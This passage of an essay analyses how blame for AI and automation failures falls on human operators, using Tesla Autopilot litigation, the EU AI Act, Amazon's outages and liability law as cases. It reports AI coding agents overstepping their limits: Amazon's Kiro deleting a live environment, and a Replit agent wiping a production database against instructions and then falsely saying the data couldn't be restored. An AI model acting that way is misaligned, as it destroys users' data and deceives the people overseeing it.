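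Someone should also be answerable to the people affected by a decision. A claimant who loses her payments needs an explanation and a way to reach somebody who can reopen the case. The reviewer may be well placed to help with both, but that doesn't mean she should take the blame, and an organisation can be answerable without her. When an Air Canada chatbot gave Jake Moffatt wrong information about bereavement fares, the airline argued before a Canadian tribunal that the chatbot was a separate legal entity. As Medsker and Virmani recount, the tribunal rejected this argument in 2024 and awarded him C$812. It held the airline responsible even though no employee had approved the chatbot's answer.

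### Clinicians as liability sinks

Lawton, Morgan and colleagues (2024) raise the same worry about medicine in *Clinicians risk becoming 'liability sinks' for artificial intelligence*. They argue that the usual way of introducing AI into healthcare reduces the clinician to a "sense check" on its recommendations while leaving her legally accountable for the decision. She is liable even though she doesn't understand how the AI reached its recommendation and has little practical control over it. This is very close to Elish and Hwang's liability sponge, except that the clinician is a trained professional who would normally expect to answer for her decisions.

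The strength of the argument depends on what the clinician can check. If an AI highlights a possible bleed on a head scan, a radiologist can look at the area and judge for herself, so it is fair to hold her responsible if she has enough time and still approves an obvious mistake. But Htin considers AI that finds tumours from patterns of pixels that no human can see. A hospital buys such a tool because it detects what its doctors can't, so it makes little sense to ask a doctor to verify the result by looking at the same image, and giving her more time wouldn't help.

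One could object that doctors have always relied on information they can't verify. A doctor doesn't repeat a blood test herself, and nobody thinks this makes her a liability sink. She is expected to notice if the result doesn't fit the patient, while the laboratory answers for the result's accuracy. Responsibility for AI could be divided in a similar way, with the clinician answering for whether a recommendation made sense for the patient, and the hospital and the supplier answering for whether the tool worked.

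That is fair only if somebody is checking the tool. Gaube and colleagues note that an AI system's performance can degrade over time, and a clinician who sees a few of its results each day is unlikely to notice. If the hospital doesn't monitor it either, the clinician will be the only person to blame. She can't avoid blame by ignoring the AI, since the mock jurors described earlier were more willing to hold a radiologist liable when an AI had flagged what he missed.

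### What the EU's AI Act asks for

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of the systems it classifies as high-risk, including those that public bodies use to decide who gets benefits. It divides the work of this oversight between providers, who develop a system, and deployers, who use it.

Under Article 14, providers must build high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. According to Baum and colleagues, this means enabling those people to understand the system's limits, watch for anomalies, interpret, disregard or reverse its output, and stop the system. The extent of these measures depends on the system's risks, autonomy and context of use. Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

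Htin complains that laws like this require a human's presence without securing the capacity to oversee anything. This is unfair to the AI Act as written, which deals with information, competence and authority. But neither article covers how much time a reviewer should have for each case. A regulator could argue that 96 seconds isn't enough for effective oversight, or that "support" includes a manageable workload. The agency could truthfully reply that its reviewer was qualified, trained and free to refuse any proposal.

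Article 14 also says that overseers should be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. Johann Laux and Hannah Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, argue that this places too much of the burden on providers, although how a deployer organises work can also cause the bias. They question whether the law should require only awareness of the risk rather than regulate the risk itself.

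Their doubt seems justified, because a reviewer who understands automation bias still has 300 proposals to get through. The training might even count against her, much as the signed form did against the freight yard monitor. After a mistake, the agency could show that she had taken a course on over-reliance and relied on the program anyway.

These duties don't apply yet, so an agency can still give its reviewer 96 seconds per case without breaching either article. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, had come into force and postponed them. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses such as hiring and benefits, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices.

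### Amazon's "user error"

The benefits reviewer and the radiologist see an AI's output before anyone acts on it. An AI agent may act without first showing anyone a proposal, so the people around it may have a different kind of control, or none.

In December 2025, Cost Explorer, an Amazon cloud service that shows customers what they are spending, failed in one region. According to the Financial Times article *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December*, it was down for 13 hours after engineers let Kiro, Amazon's AI coding agent, make changes. Four people familiar with the matter said Kiro chose to "delete and recreate the environment" in which the service ran.

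Amazon replied publicly in February 2026 that the cause was user error, specifically "misconfigured access controls", and not AI. It said the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or with a manual change. It also called the event extremely limited and said no customers had contacted it about the interruption.

Amazon is right that the access controls mattered, because Kiro couldn't have deleted anything without permission. But the broad permission and Kiro's choice of action both count as causes under the test that Porter and colleagues propose. An engineer with the same permission could have deleted the environment by hand, but this doesn't show how likely an engineer would have been to fix a problem that way. Amazon told the Financial Times that it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools.

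The term "user error" also doesn't make clear who made the error. Amazon said that Kiro by default asks for authorisation before acting, but that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected". If the engineer didn't know this either, he could hardly have guarded against it. Employees told the Financial Times that Amazon treated its AI tools as extensions of their operators and gave the tools the same permissions. They also said that the engineers involved hadn't needed a second person's approval, which is normally required. Amazon had also set a target for 80 percent of its developers to use AI for coding at least once a week, and was tracking who did.

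Amazon introduced mandatory peer review for access to live systems and gave staff more training. These changes suggest a broader problem than its explanation did, because Amazon would have had less reason to change the rules for everyone if it thought one careless user was the whole problem.

Medsker and Virmani treat the outage as a textbook moral crumple zone, in which the engineer absorbed liability for a failure that no human could have prevented. The evidence better supports the weaker claim that Amazon's wording directs attention towards a user and away from the agent and the company's own rules about permissions. Amazon didn't name the engineer, and neither its statement nor the newspaper's report says that he was penalised. People could also have prevented the outage by narrowing the permissions or keeping the second approval, and the engineer may have been one of them.

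Another dispute followed within weeks, this time about outages on Amazon's shopping site. Ars Technica's *After outages, Amazon to make senior engineers sign off on AI-assisted changes* (2026) reported on a briefing note that listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the factors in a "trend of incidents". Fortune (2026) added that, according to CNBC, someone had deleted the reference to AI before the meeting.

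Amazon said that only one of the incidents involved AI tools and that none involved AI-written code. In that incident, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon nevertheless called the cause "unrelated to AI" and described it as a user error that its systems had let spread too far.

In this incident, the engineer was much more like the benefits reviewer, because he received the AI's advice and acted on it himself. He may deserve some of the blame if he could easily have seen that the wiki was old. But it is hard to describe bad advice from an AI tool as unrelated to AI, and whoever was supposed to update the wiki also contributed. To its credit, Amazon acknowledged that its own systems had made the damage worse.

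Amazon denied that it was introducing new approval requirements for engineers who use AI. Requiring senior engineers to approve every AI-assisted change would have helped only if they had time to read the changes. Otherwise, the requirement would only have passed the 300 proposals to more senior people.

### Setting an agent's limits in advance

Approving each action becomes impractical when an agent takes hundreds of them. Baum and colleagues imagine a secretary agent that handles dozens of emails an hour for the head of a research group. If she approves every reply, she might as well write them herself, but if she only reads summaries later, she will be too late to prevent some of the harm. For example, the agent might reasonably decline a student's request for a meeting because the slot is taken. After a week of such decisions, she may find that it has turned away mostly students, because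 they tend to ask at short notice.

Under a proposal called "anticipatory oversight", a person does much of the supervising before the agent starts. She writes down what the agent is for, what it may and may not do, which values should guide it in cases the rules don't cover, and when it must stop and ask her. Afterwards she reviews what it did and changes the instructions if she finds a problem, such as students losing out. She still approves some actions individually, but she decides in advance which ones need approval.

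Written limits only work if something enforces them. Medsker and Virmani describe how Jason Lemkin told an AI coding agent he was trying out from Replit in 2025 not to touch live data. The agent wiped a database with records on more than 1,200 executives anyway. It then told him he couldn't restore the data, but he later restored it by hand. Lemkin had set a clear limit in advance, so it would be wrong to blame him for not setting one. There was no technical barrier between the agent and the live database until Replit added one afterwards.

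Baum and colleagues would assign responsibility in much the same way. If a person sets poor limits for an agent or never checks what it did, she is responsible for the failure. If she sets good limits and the agent ignores them, or the system can't turn them into something the agent follows, the provider is responsible. Even when she has done everything properly, they would have her account for any harm, like the freight yard manager. She could show that her limits were reasonable, or admit that they were inadequate and explain why she couldn't have known.

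On this account, responsibility moves towards the people who set an agent's permissions. That is usually an improvement, because they can act before an emergency and take days over a decision that a reviewer has to make in seconds. In the Amazon outage, for example, the most useful questions are who gave the engineer's role such broad permissions and who decided that Kiro should inherit them.

However, the person who sets the permissions can become a crumple zone too. Suppose a company tells every employee to use an agent and gives each of them a page of forty settings, most of which they don't understand. If an agent later deletes something important, the company can point to the box the employee ticked. Baum and colleagues recognise part of this danger. They warn that documented limits and regular inspections can turn into "oversight theatre", which creates an appearance of control, and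 that an employer's policies may dictate much of what a person can write. They also think that people should postpone using a high-risk agent if nobody can make it properly overseeable.

An investigator should therefore ask the same questions about the person who set the agent's permissions as about the benefits reviewer. The investigator should ask whether she knew what the agent could do with those permissions, whether she had the time and expertise to judge the risk, and whether she could have kept the permissions narrow or refused to use the agent, given that her employer was counting how often she used it.

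## Whether liability explains where the boundary is drawn

Companies often gain when the blame for a failure stops at the operator, so one may suspect that they put people beside their machines for that purpose. This suspicion combines three claims. The weakest is that a company pays less when the boundary is drawn narrowly around the operator. A stronger claim is that the company benefits and knows it. The strongest is that the company drew the boundary there because of the benefit. Elish doesn't commit herself to this last claim, since she writes that a person may become a moral crumple zone "accidentally or intentionally".

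We can test whether a narrow boundary saves a company money by comparing what it owes when a court blames the operator with what it would owe otherwise. The company's legal arguments and contracts can show that it knows about the saving. Proving that it chose the boundary for that reason is much harder. That would take either records from the time of the design, such as an email rejecting a safer version because it would make the company answerable, or a design that makes no sense except as protection against lawsuits.

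### What a share of the blame is worth

In *Benavides*, the Key Largo case, the victims' losses came to $129 million. The jury put 67 percent of the blame on the driver, George McGee, which saved Tesla about $86 million. Fortune (2025) reported that McGee had settled separately with the victims, so they probably can't collect that money from him.

Punitive damages could increase the saving. Florida normally limits them to three times the compensatory damages, and the parties disagree about which figure to triple. In *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), four business groups argue for tripling only Tesla's share. On that reading, moving one percentage point of blame from Tesla to McGee would save Tesla $1.29 million in compensatory damages and up to $3.87 million in punitive damages. The trial judge, Beth Bloom, based the limit on the whole loss, which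 would allow punitive damages of up to $387 million regardless of the driver's share of the blame.

A company saves much less money by blaming an operator who is its own employee. Employers generally have to pay for harm that their staff negligently cause at work, so Uber could not have defeated a claim by Elaine Herzberg's family just by showing that Rafaela Vasquez was careless. Blaming her might still have protected Uber's reputation or helped it avoid prosecution. The financial motive is strongest for a firm that sells a machine to its operator, as Tesla does. People blamed the control-room staff at Three Mile Island and the pilots of Flight 447 even though they were employees, so liability for damages can't fully explain moral crumple zones.

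Tesla knows that it benefits when drivers are held responsible. In seeking to overturn the verdict, it said that carmakers "do not insure the world against harms caused by reckless drivers", as Virginia Business reported. According to Electrek, a lobbying firm recently began representing Tesla in Florida on liability for driver-assistance systems. A bill in the state senate would have limited that liability and allowed punitive damages only in narrow circumstances, but it died in committee in March. None of this shows what Tesla intended when it designed Autopilot years earlier, because a company facing a $243 million verdict would blame the driver either way.

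The court rulings don't settle the question of motive either, because they are about what Tesla knew of the danger, not why it made the driver responsible. Before the trial, Judge Bloom wrote that a reasonable jury could find that Tesla had recklessly disregarded human life "for the sake of developing their product and maximizing profit" (Fortune, 2025). She was deciding only whether the jury could consider punitive damages, and wanting to sell a product is different from wanting someone else to take the blame for it. In another case over a 2019 crash, a Florida appeals court rejected punitive damages because the driver's widow had not proved that Tesla likely knew its feature would cause death or serious injury (Capriel, 2025, *Tesla Wins Punitive Damages Appeal In Fla. Fatal Crash Suit*).

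### Manuals, labels and contracts

Tesla tells owners in the manual that Autopilot may not work properly in some conditions. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, examined 106 crashes for *Autopilot & First Responder Scenes* (2022). In about a quarter of them, the main factor seemed to be that the driver had used the system in such conditions, for example in snow or on a road that wasn't a limited-access highway.

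The cars had let those drivers turn the system on. Tesla could have used geofencing, which restricts a feature to suitable roads, and the *Benavides* plaintiffs argued that it should have. A company that puts a limit in the manual but not in the car gains a defence in court without preventing the crash. This fits the suspicion about motive, but Tesla may have had other reasons not to geofence. Customers like a feature that works in more places, and a geofence relies on maps that may be wrong. The warning is true and useful, so Tesla would have good reason to print it even if nobody could sue.

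I think the names of these systems count against the claim that liability drove Tesla's decisions. NHTSA wrote in *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024), the report that closed its investigation, that "Autopilot" suggests that drivers are not in control. Other carmakers generally preferred words such as "assist" or "team". A company worried mainly about lawsuits would have chosen similar words, because the name "Autopilot" gave the *Benavides* plaintiffs one of their best arguments, so Tesla more likely chose it to sell cars.

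Tesla now calls its more advanced system "FSD (Supervised)", short for Full Self-Driving. "Supervised" means that the driver is responsible for a car that the rest of the name describes as driving itself. On its safety page, Tesla calls the system's safety benefit "clear and undeniable". The label may well reflect legal caution, but drivers also need to know that they must supervise the car. A better test of Tesla's intentions is whether the car makes supervision effective by detecting when drivers stop watching and giving them time to respond.

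Suppliers are more open about liability in their contracts. The terms of use that OpenAI introduced in December 2024 for users outside Europe require them to check output for accuracy before relying on it, with human review where appropriate. The same terms limit the company's liability to the greater of $100 or what the user paid over the previous year. Some suppliers also ask business customers for an indemnity, a promise to cover claims made against the supplier.

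Lawyers write such clauses to limit or move liability, so all three claims hold for the clause itself. But a supplier's contract doesn't explain why a hospital that buys the software gives a doctor only seconds to check each result. The hospital may be short of staff or believe that the software rarely fails. A patient who never agreed to the contract can usually still sue the supplier. Under an indemnity, the hospital would then have to pay the supplier's bill, but it could still tell the public that its doctor should have caught the mistake.

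### Autopilot's last second

A popular accusation against Tesla is that Autopilot switches itself off just before a crash so that the company can say a human was driving. The accusation draws on an NHTSA review of sixteen crashes in which Teslas hit emergency or road-maintenance vehicles. NHTSA found that on average Autopilot "aborted vehicle control less than one second prior to the first impact". Most people need longer than that to take over, so it would be unfair to transfer responsibility to them then.

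But switching off so late would help Tesla only if whoever counted or judged the crash treated it as manual driving. In its 2020 Impact Report, Tesla stated that it counts any crash in which Autopilot was deactivated within the previous five seconds. It applies the same limit to its newer system. Tesla says the limit is meant to include crashes where "the system aborts on its own shortly before impact", according to *Tesla releases detailed safety report after Waymo co-CEO called for more data*. Federal reporting covers crashes in which the driver used the system within the previous 30 seconds, according to MalaysiaNow's *Tesla driver-assistance involved in 273 US crashes, says report*.

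NHTSA didn't say why Autopilot gave up control, and it counted all sixteen crashes as Autopilot crashes. A system might disengage late because it detects only at the last moment that it can't handle the situation. That would be a serious weakness, but it could happen without any plan to blame the driver. The published evidence doesn't prove the accusation of deliberate blame-shifting, and the counting rules make the accusation less plausible.

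But those rules apply to statistics, not to what a company tells reporters or a jury. Someone could truthfully say that Autopilot was off at the moment of impact and still mislead listeners by leaving out how long it had been off.

The five-second rule can also miss crashes in which the driver was confused for longer. NHTSA found 55 crashes in which drivers seemed to have accidentally switched off the automatic steering while the car kept controlling its speed. Of these crashes, 43 came within five seconds. The other twelve may fall outside Tesla's count, although those drivers could still have believed that the car was steering.

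A larger gap in Tesla's data comes from crashes in which no airbag deploys. Tesla receives automatic data mostly on crashes in which airbags or similar devices deploy, and NHTSA found that only 18 percent of crashes reported to the police involve airbag deployment. *New Tesla FSD safety data*, by Koopman, an engineer who works on the safety of automated vehicles, lists many other problems with the company's comparisons. These problems probably do more than disengagement in the last second before a crash to make Tesla's software look safer than it is.

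We also can't learn much from the last second about what the drivers could have done. Where NHTSA had video, the emergency scene would have been visible for an average of eight seconds before impact. In eleven crashes with more detailed data, no driver took evasive action between five and two seconds before impact, even though every car had detected the driver's hands on the wheel. The drivers had time to act, and Tesla's check on their attention had not kept them watching the road.

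### The briefs in Tesla's appeal

The business groups that support Tesla's appeal focus on McGee's recklessness. They write that he was steering with one hand and pressing the accelerator while he felt around for his phone. They argue that this overrode the car's safety features and that no car on sale in 2019 would have prevented the crash. If that is right, he was more like the Texas driver who overrode the automation than like someone who had let Autopilot drive.

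The plaintiffs had argued that the car should have had geofencing, a camera to check that the driver was watching the road, and automatic braking for obstacles outside its lane. The Chamber and its allies reply that these features were not standard in 2019, so ordinary buyers would not have expected them. They add that braking for objects outside the lane could make a car stop for no reason and cause a crash behind it. They also warn that juries tend to judge old designs by what later became normal.

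The point about braking is reasonable, but the rest of the argument is weaker. General Motors had sold a Cadillac with geofencing and a driver-facing camera since 2017, so two of the three features were available even if they weren't common. When NHTSA later compared Autopilot with rival systems, it called Tesla "an industry outlier" for combining weak checks on drivers with few limits on where they could use the system. The agency had written in 2022 that a driver's misuse doesn't rule out a defect, particularly if the misuse is foreseeable.

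The groups argue that a manufacturer has no duty to warn of obvious dangers, and that everyone knows not to search for a phone while speeding through a stop sign. This is true, but the limits of a car that steers and brakes by itself are less obvious. The groups also say Tesla's warnings covered exactly this situation. The plaintiffs answered in September that the jury had heard enough evidence to find that McGee was misled about Autopilot's safety (Curley, 2026, *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*).

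Other supporters focus on the $200 million in punitive damages. The Washington Legal Foundation argues that Tesla did nothing reprehensible enough to deserve punishment (*WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla*, 2026). Electrek reports that the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia argue more generally that excessive punitive damages deter innovation that benefits society. By November, Tesla was still urging the court to throw out the verdict (Curley, *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*, 2026).

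### Defending a narrow boundary

A company's self-interest doesn't make its arguments wrong, and there are good reasons for holding the nearest person responsible. Those reasons are hardest to defend when the operator could not have prevented the harm, as with the freight yard monitor who needed four seconds to stop a cart and had only two.

A narrow boundary makes it clear whose job it is to act. If several people share a duty to watch, each may leave it to the others, and a driver who knows that she alone must brake is more likely to be ready. This is a good reason to give the freight yard monitor a definite task, but it doesn't justify blaming her for an injury she had no time to prevent. The yard's manager could have had an equally clear duty, such as keeping the carts slow enough for an ordinary person to stop them.

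Blame can also deter carelessness. Letting McGee off in *Benavides* would have suggested to other drivers that they could be careless without being blamed. NHTSA's closing report suggests that many drivers could have done better. In 59 of 109 frontal crashes, an attentive driver would have seen the hazard at least five seconds before impact. The hazard was visible for less than two seconds in only eight, and even then quick braking might have made the crash less severe.

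But threats work only on people who can change what happens. No punishment would have made the monitor react two seconds faster, and blaming her could leave her manager with less reason to slow the carts. Even when drivers have a choice, a threat may not be enough. McGee's car had locked him out of Autopilot for inattention 23 times in three months, including once on the drive that ended in the crash, according to Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects*. Each time, he could restore it by shifting into park and back into drive. An expert for the plaintiffs thought a longer lockout would have prevented the crash. Tesla called that speculative, but the judge let the jury hear it. McGee already risked prosecution, injury and death every time he looked away, so a stricter lockout might well have changed his behaviour more than the threat of blame did.

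An operator's actions are also usually easier to prove, as they were with Vasquez, and cheap, quick trials matter to victims. For the freight yard monitor, though, the evidence that is easy to get shows only that she pressed the button too late. The company probably holds the records that would show whether she could have pressed it in time.

How easily an explanation can be proved therefore depends partly on what companies disclose. In October 2025, as Electrek reported, Judge Bloom sanctioned Tesla for "willful" and "deliberate" violations after an independent researcher recovered crash data that the company had told the plaintiffs did not exist. If courts favour the explanation that is easiest to prove, a company has a reason to make its own role hard to prove.

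The most serious argument is about innovation. The Chamber and its allies point out that the plaintiffs claimed only that a car with Autopilot needed the missing features, not that every car did. Tesla might therefore have reduced its risk of liability by leaving out driver assistance, even if that made its cars less safe. They call this an "innovation tax". An association of plaintiffs' lawyers replied that liability encourages innovation by giving companies a reason to make safer products (Curley (2026), in *Plaintiffs Bar Says $243M Tesla Verdict Doesn't Hurt Innovation*). Both effects are possible, and the size of each is an empirical question. The Chamber's brief doesn't name any safety feature that a carmaker has dropped because of a verdict.

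If the business groups are right that large verdicts keep useful technology off the market, a legislature could cap damages or require insurance that spreads the cost over everyone who uses the technology. Neither would require a finding that the monitor was at fault. Protecting innovation is a reason to limit what companies pay, but it has no bearing on what the operator deserves.

### Laws that move the boundary

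In Britain, the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 takes some of the blame off the person in the driver's seat. When a car has been approved as self-driving and its system is on, that person is a "user in charge" and can't be convicted of offences that arise from how the car drives, such as speeding or dangerous driving. She is still responsible for other things, such as insurance, and she must take over if the car signals her to and gives her the amount of time its approval requires. Once that time runs out, she counts as the driver again. The company behind the system answers to the regulator for how the car drives itself. In June 2025, the government said it aimed to implement the whole Act in the second half of 2027.

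The immunity doesn't cover a driver who supervises a system that lacks approval. A company that never applies for approval leaves its customers with full responsibility, even if its car drives itself most of the time. To limit this, the Act makes it an offence to market a vehicle in a way likely to confuse people about whether it can drive itself safely without supervision.

*The Awkward Middle for Automated Vehicles* (2023), by the law professor William Widen and Philip Koopman, addresses cases that the British immunity leaves out, in which a human and a computer share the driving. They propose that courts treat the computer as a driver with the same duty of care as a person, and hold the manufacturer liable for its negligence. A victim would then need to show only that the car drove worse than a careful human would have, without finding the fault in its software. They would also protect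 the human from blame for a reasonable time after the car signals her to take over. Drivers in simulators needed eight to ten seconds to steer normally again, so a much shorter period would protect few of them. This is an academic proposal with no legal force.

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive, 2024/2853, changes what victims have to prove. It applies to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026, and it treats software, including AI, as a product. A victim has to prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that anyone was careless. If the manufacturer fails to disclose relevant evidence when a court orders it to, the court must presume that the product was defective. The court can also presume a defect when the technology is so complex that proving one would be excessively difficult, provided that the victim shows one was likely.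 This answers much of the argument from ease of proof, because companies no longer benefit from withholding evidence.

The directive also bars manufacturers from using contracts to escape liability to injured people. But it keeps a defence for defects that nobody could have discovered with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time, which gives innovative companies some protection.

To see how the British and European rules differ, suppose a car that is driving itself hits a cyclist it failed to detect, breaking her leg. The woman in the driver's seat is reading, and the car gives her no warning. The cyclist's losses are 100,000 pounds or euros.

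In Britain, if the car was approved and the new regime was in force, the car's insurer would pay the cyclist the £100,000 under the earlier Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, and could then try to recover the money from the manufacturer. The woman in the driver's seat would owe the cyclist nothing and would have committed no driving offence. If the company had sold the same car as a supervised system, she would have been an ordinary driver reading at the wheel. Her insurer would still pay, but the reason would be her negligence, and she could be prosecuted.

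Under the EU directive, the cyclist could sue the manufacturer. If she proved that the car was defective, the manufacturer would owe her the whole €100,000, even if the court thought the driver was careless too. The manufacturer could then seek a contribution from the driver under national law. The cyclist could also claim on the car's ordinary motor insurance. If a Florida jury divided the same loss as the jury did in *Benavides*, the manufacturer would owe only €33,000 in compensation, and the cyclist would have to pursue the driver for the rest.

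These laws do much less for people whom AI harms without injuring them. The EU directive covers death, injury, damaged property and lost data, but not purely financial losses or discrimination, so the benefits claimant whose payments stop because of a program's mistake can't use it. The AI Liability Directive, proposed in 2022, might have helped her sue over careless use of AI. It would have made companies disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, in some cases, presumed that their carelessness had caused the system's output. The European Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and it did so later that year. The claimant has to rely on national law and the AI Act's rules about oversight, and she may still find it easiest to learn the name of the reviewer who approved the decision.
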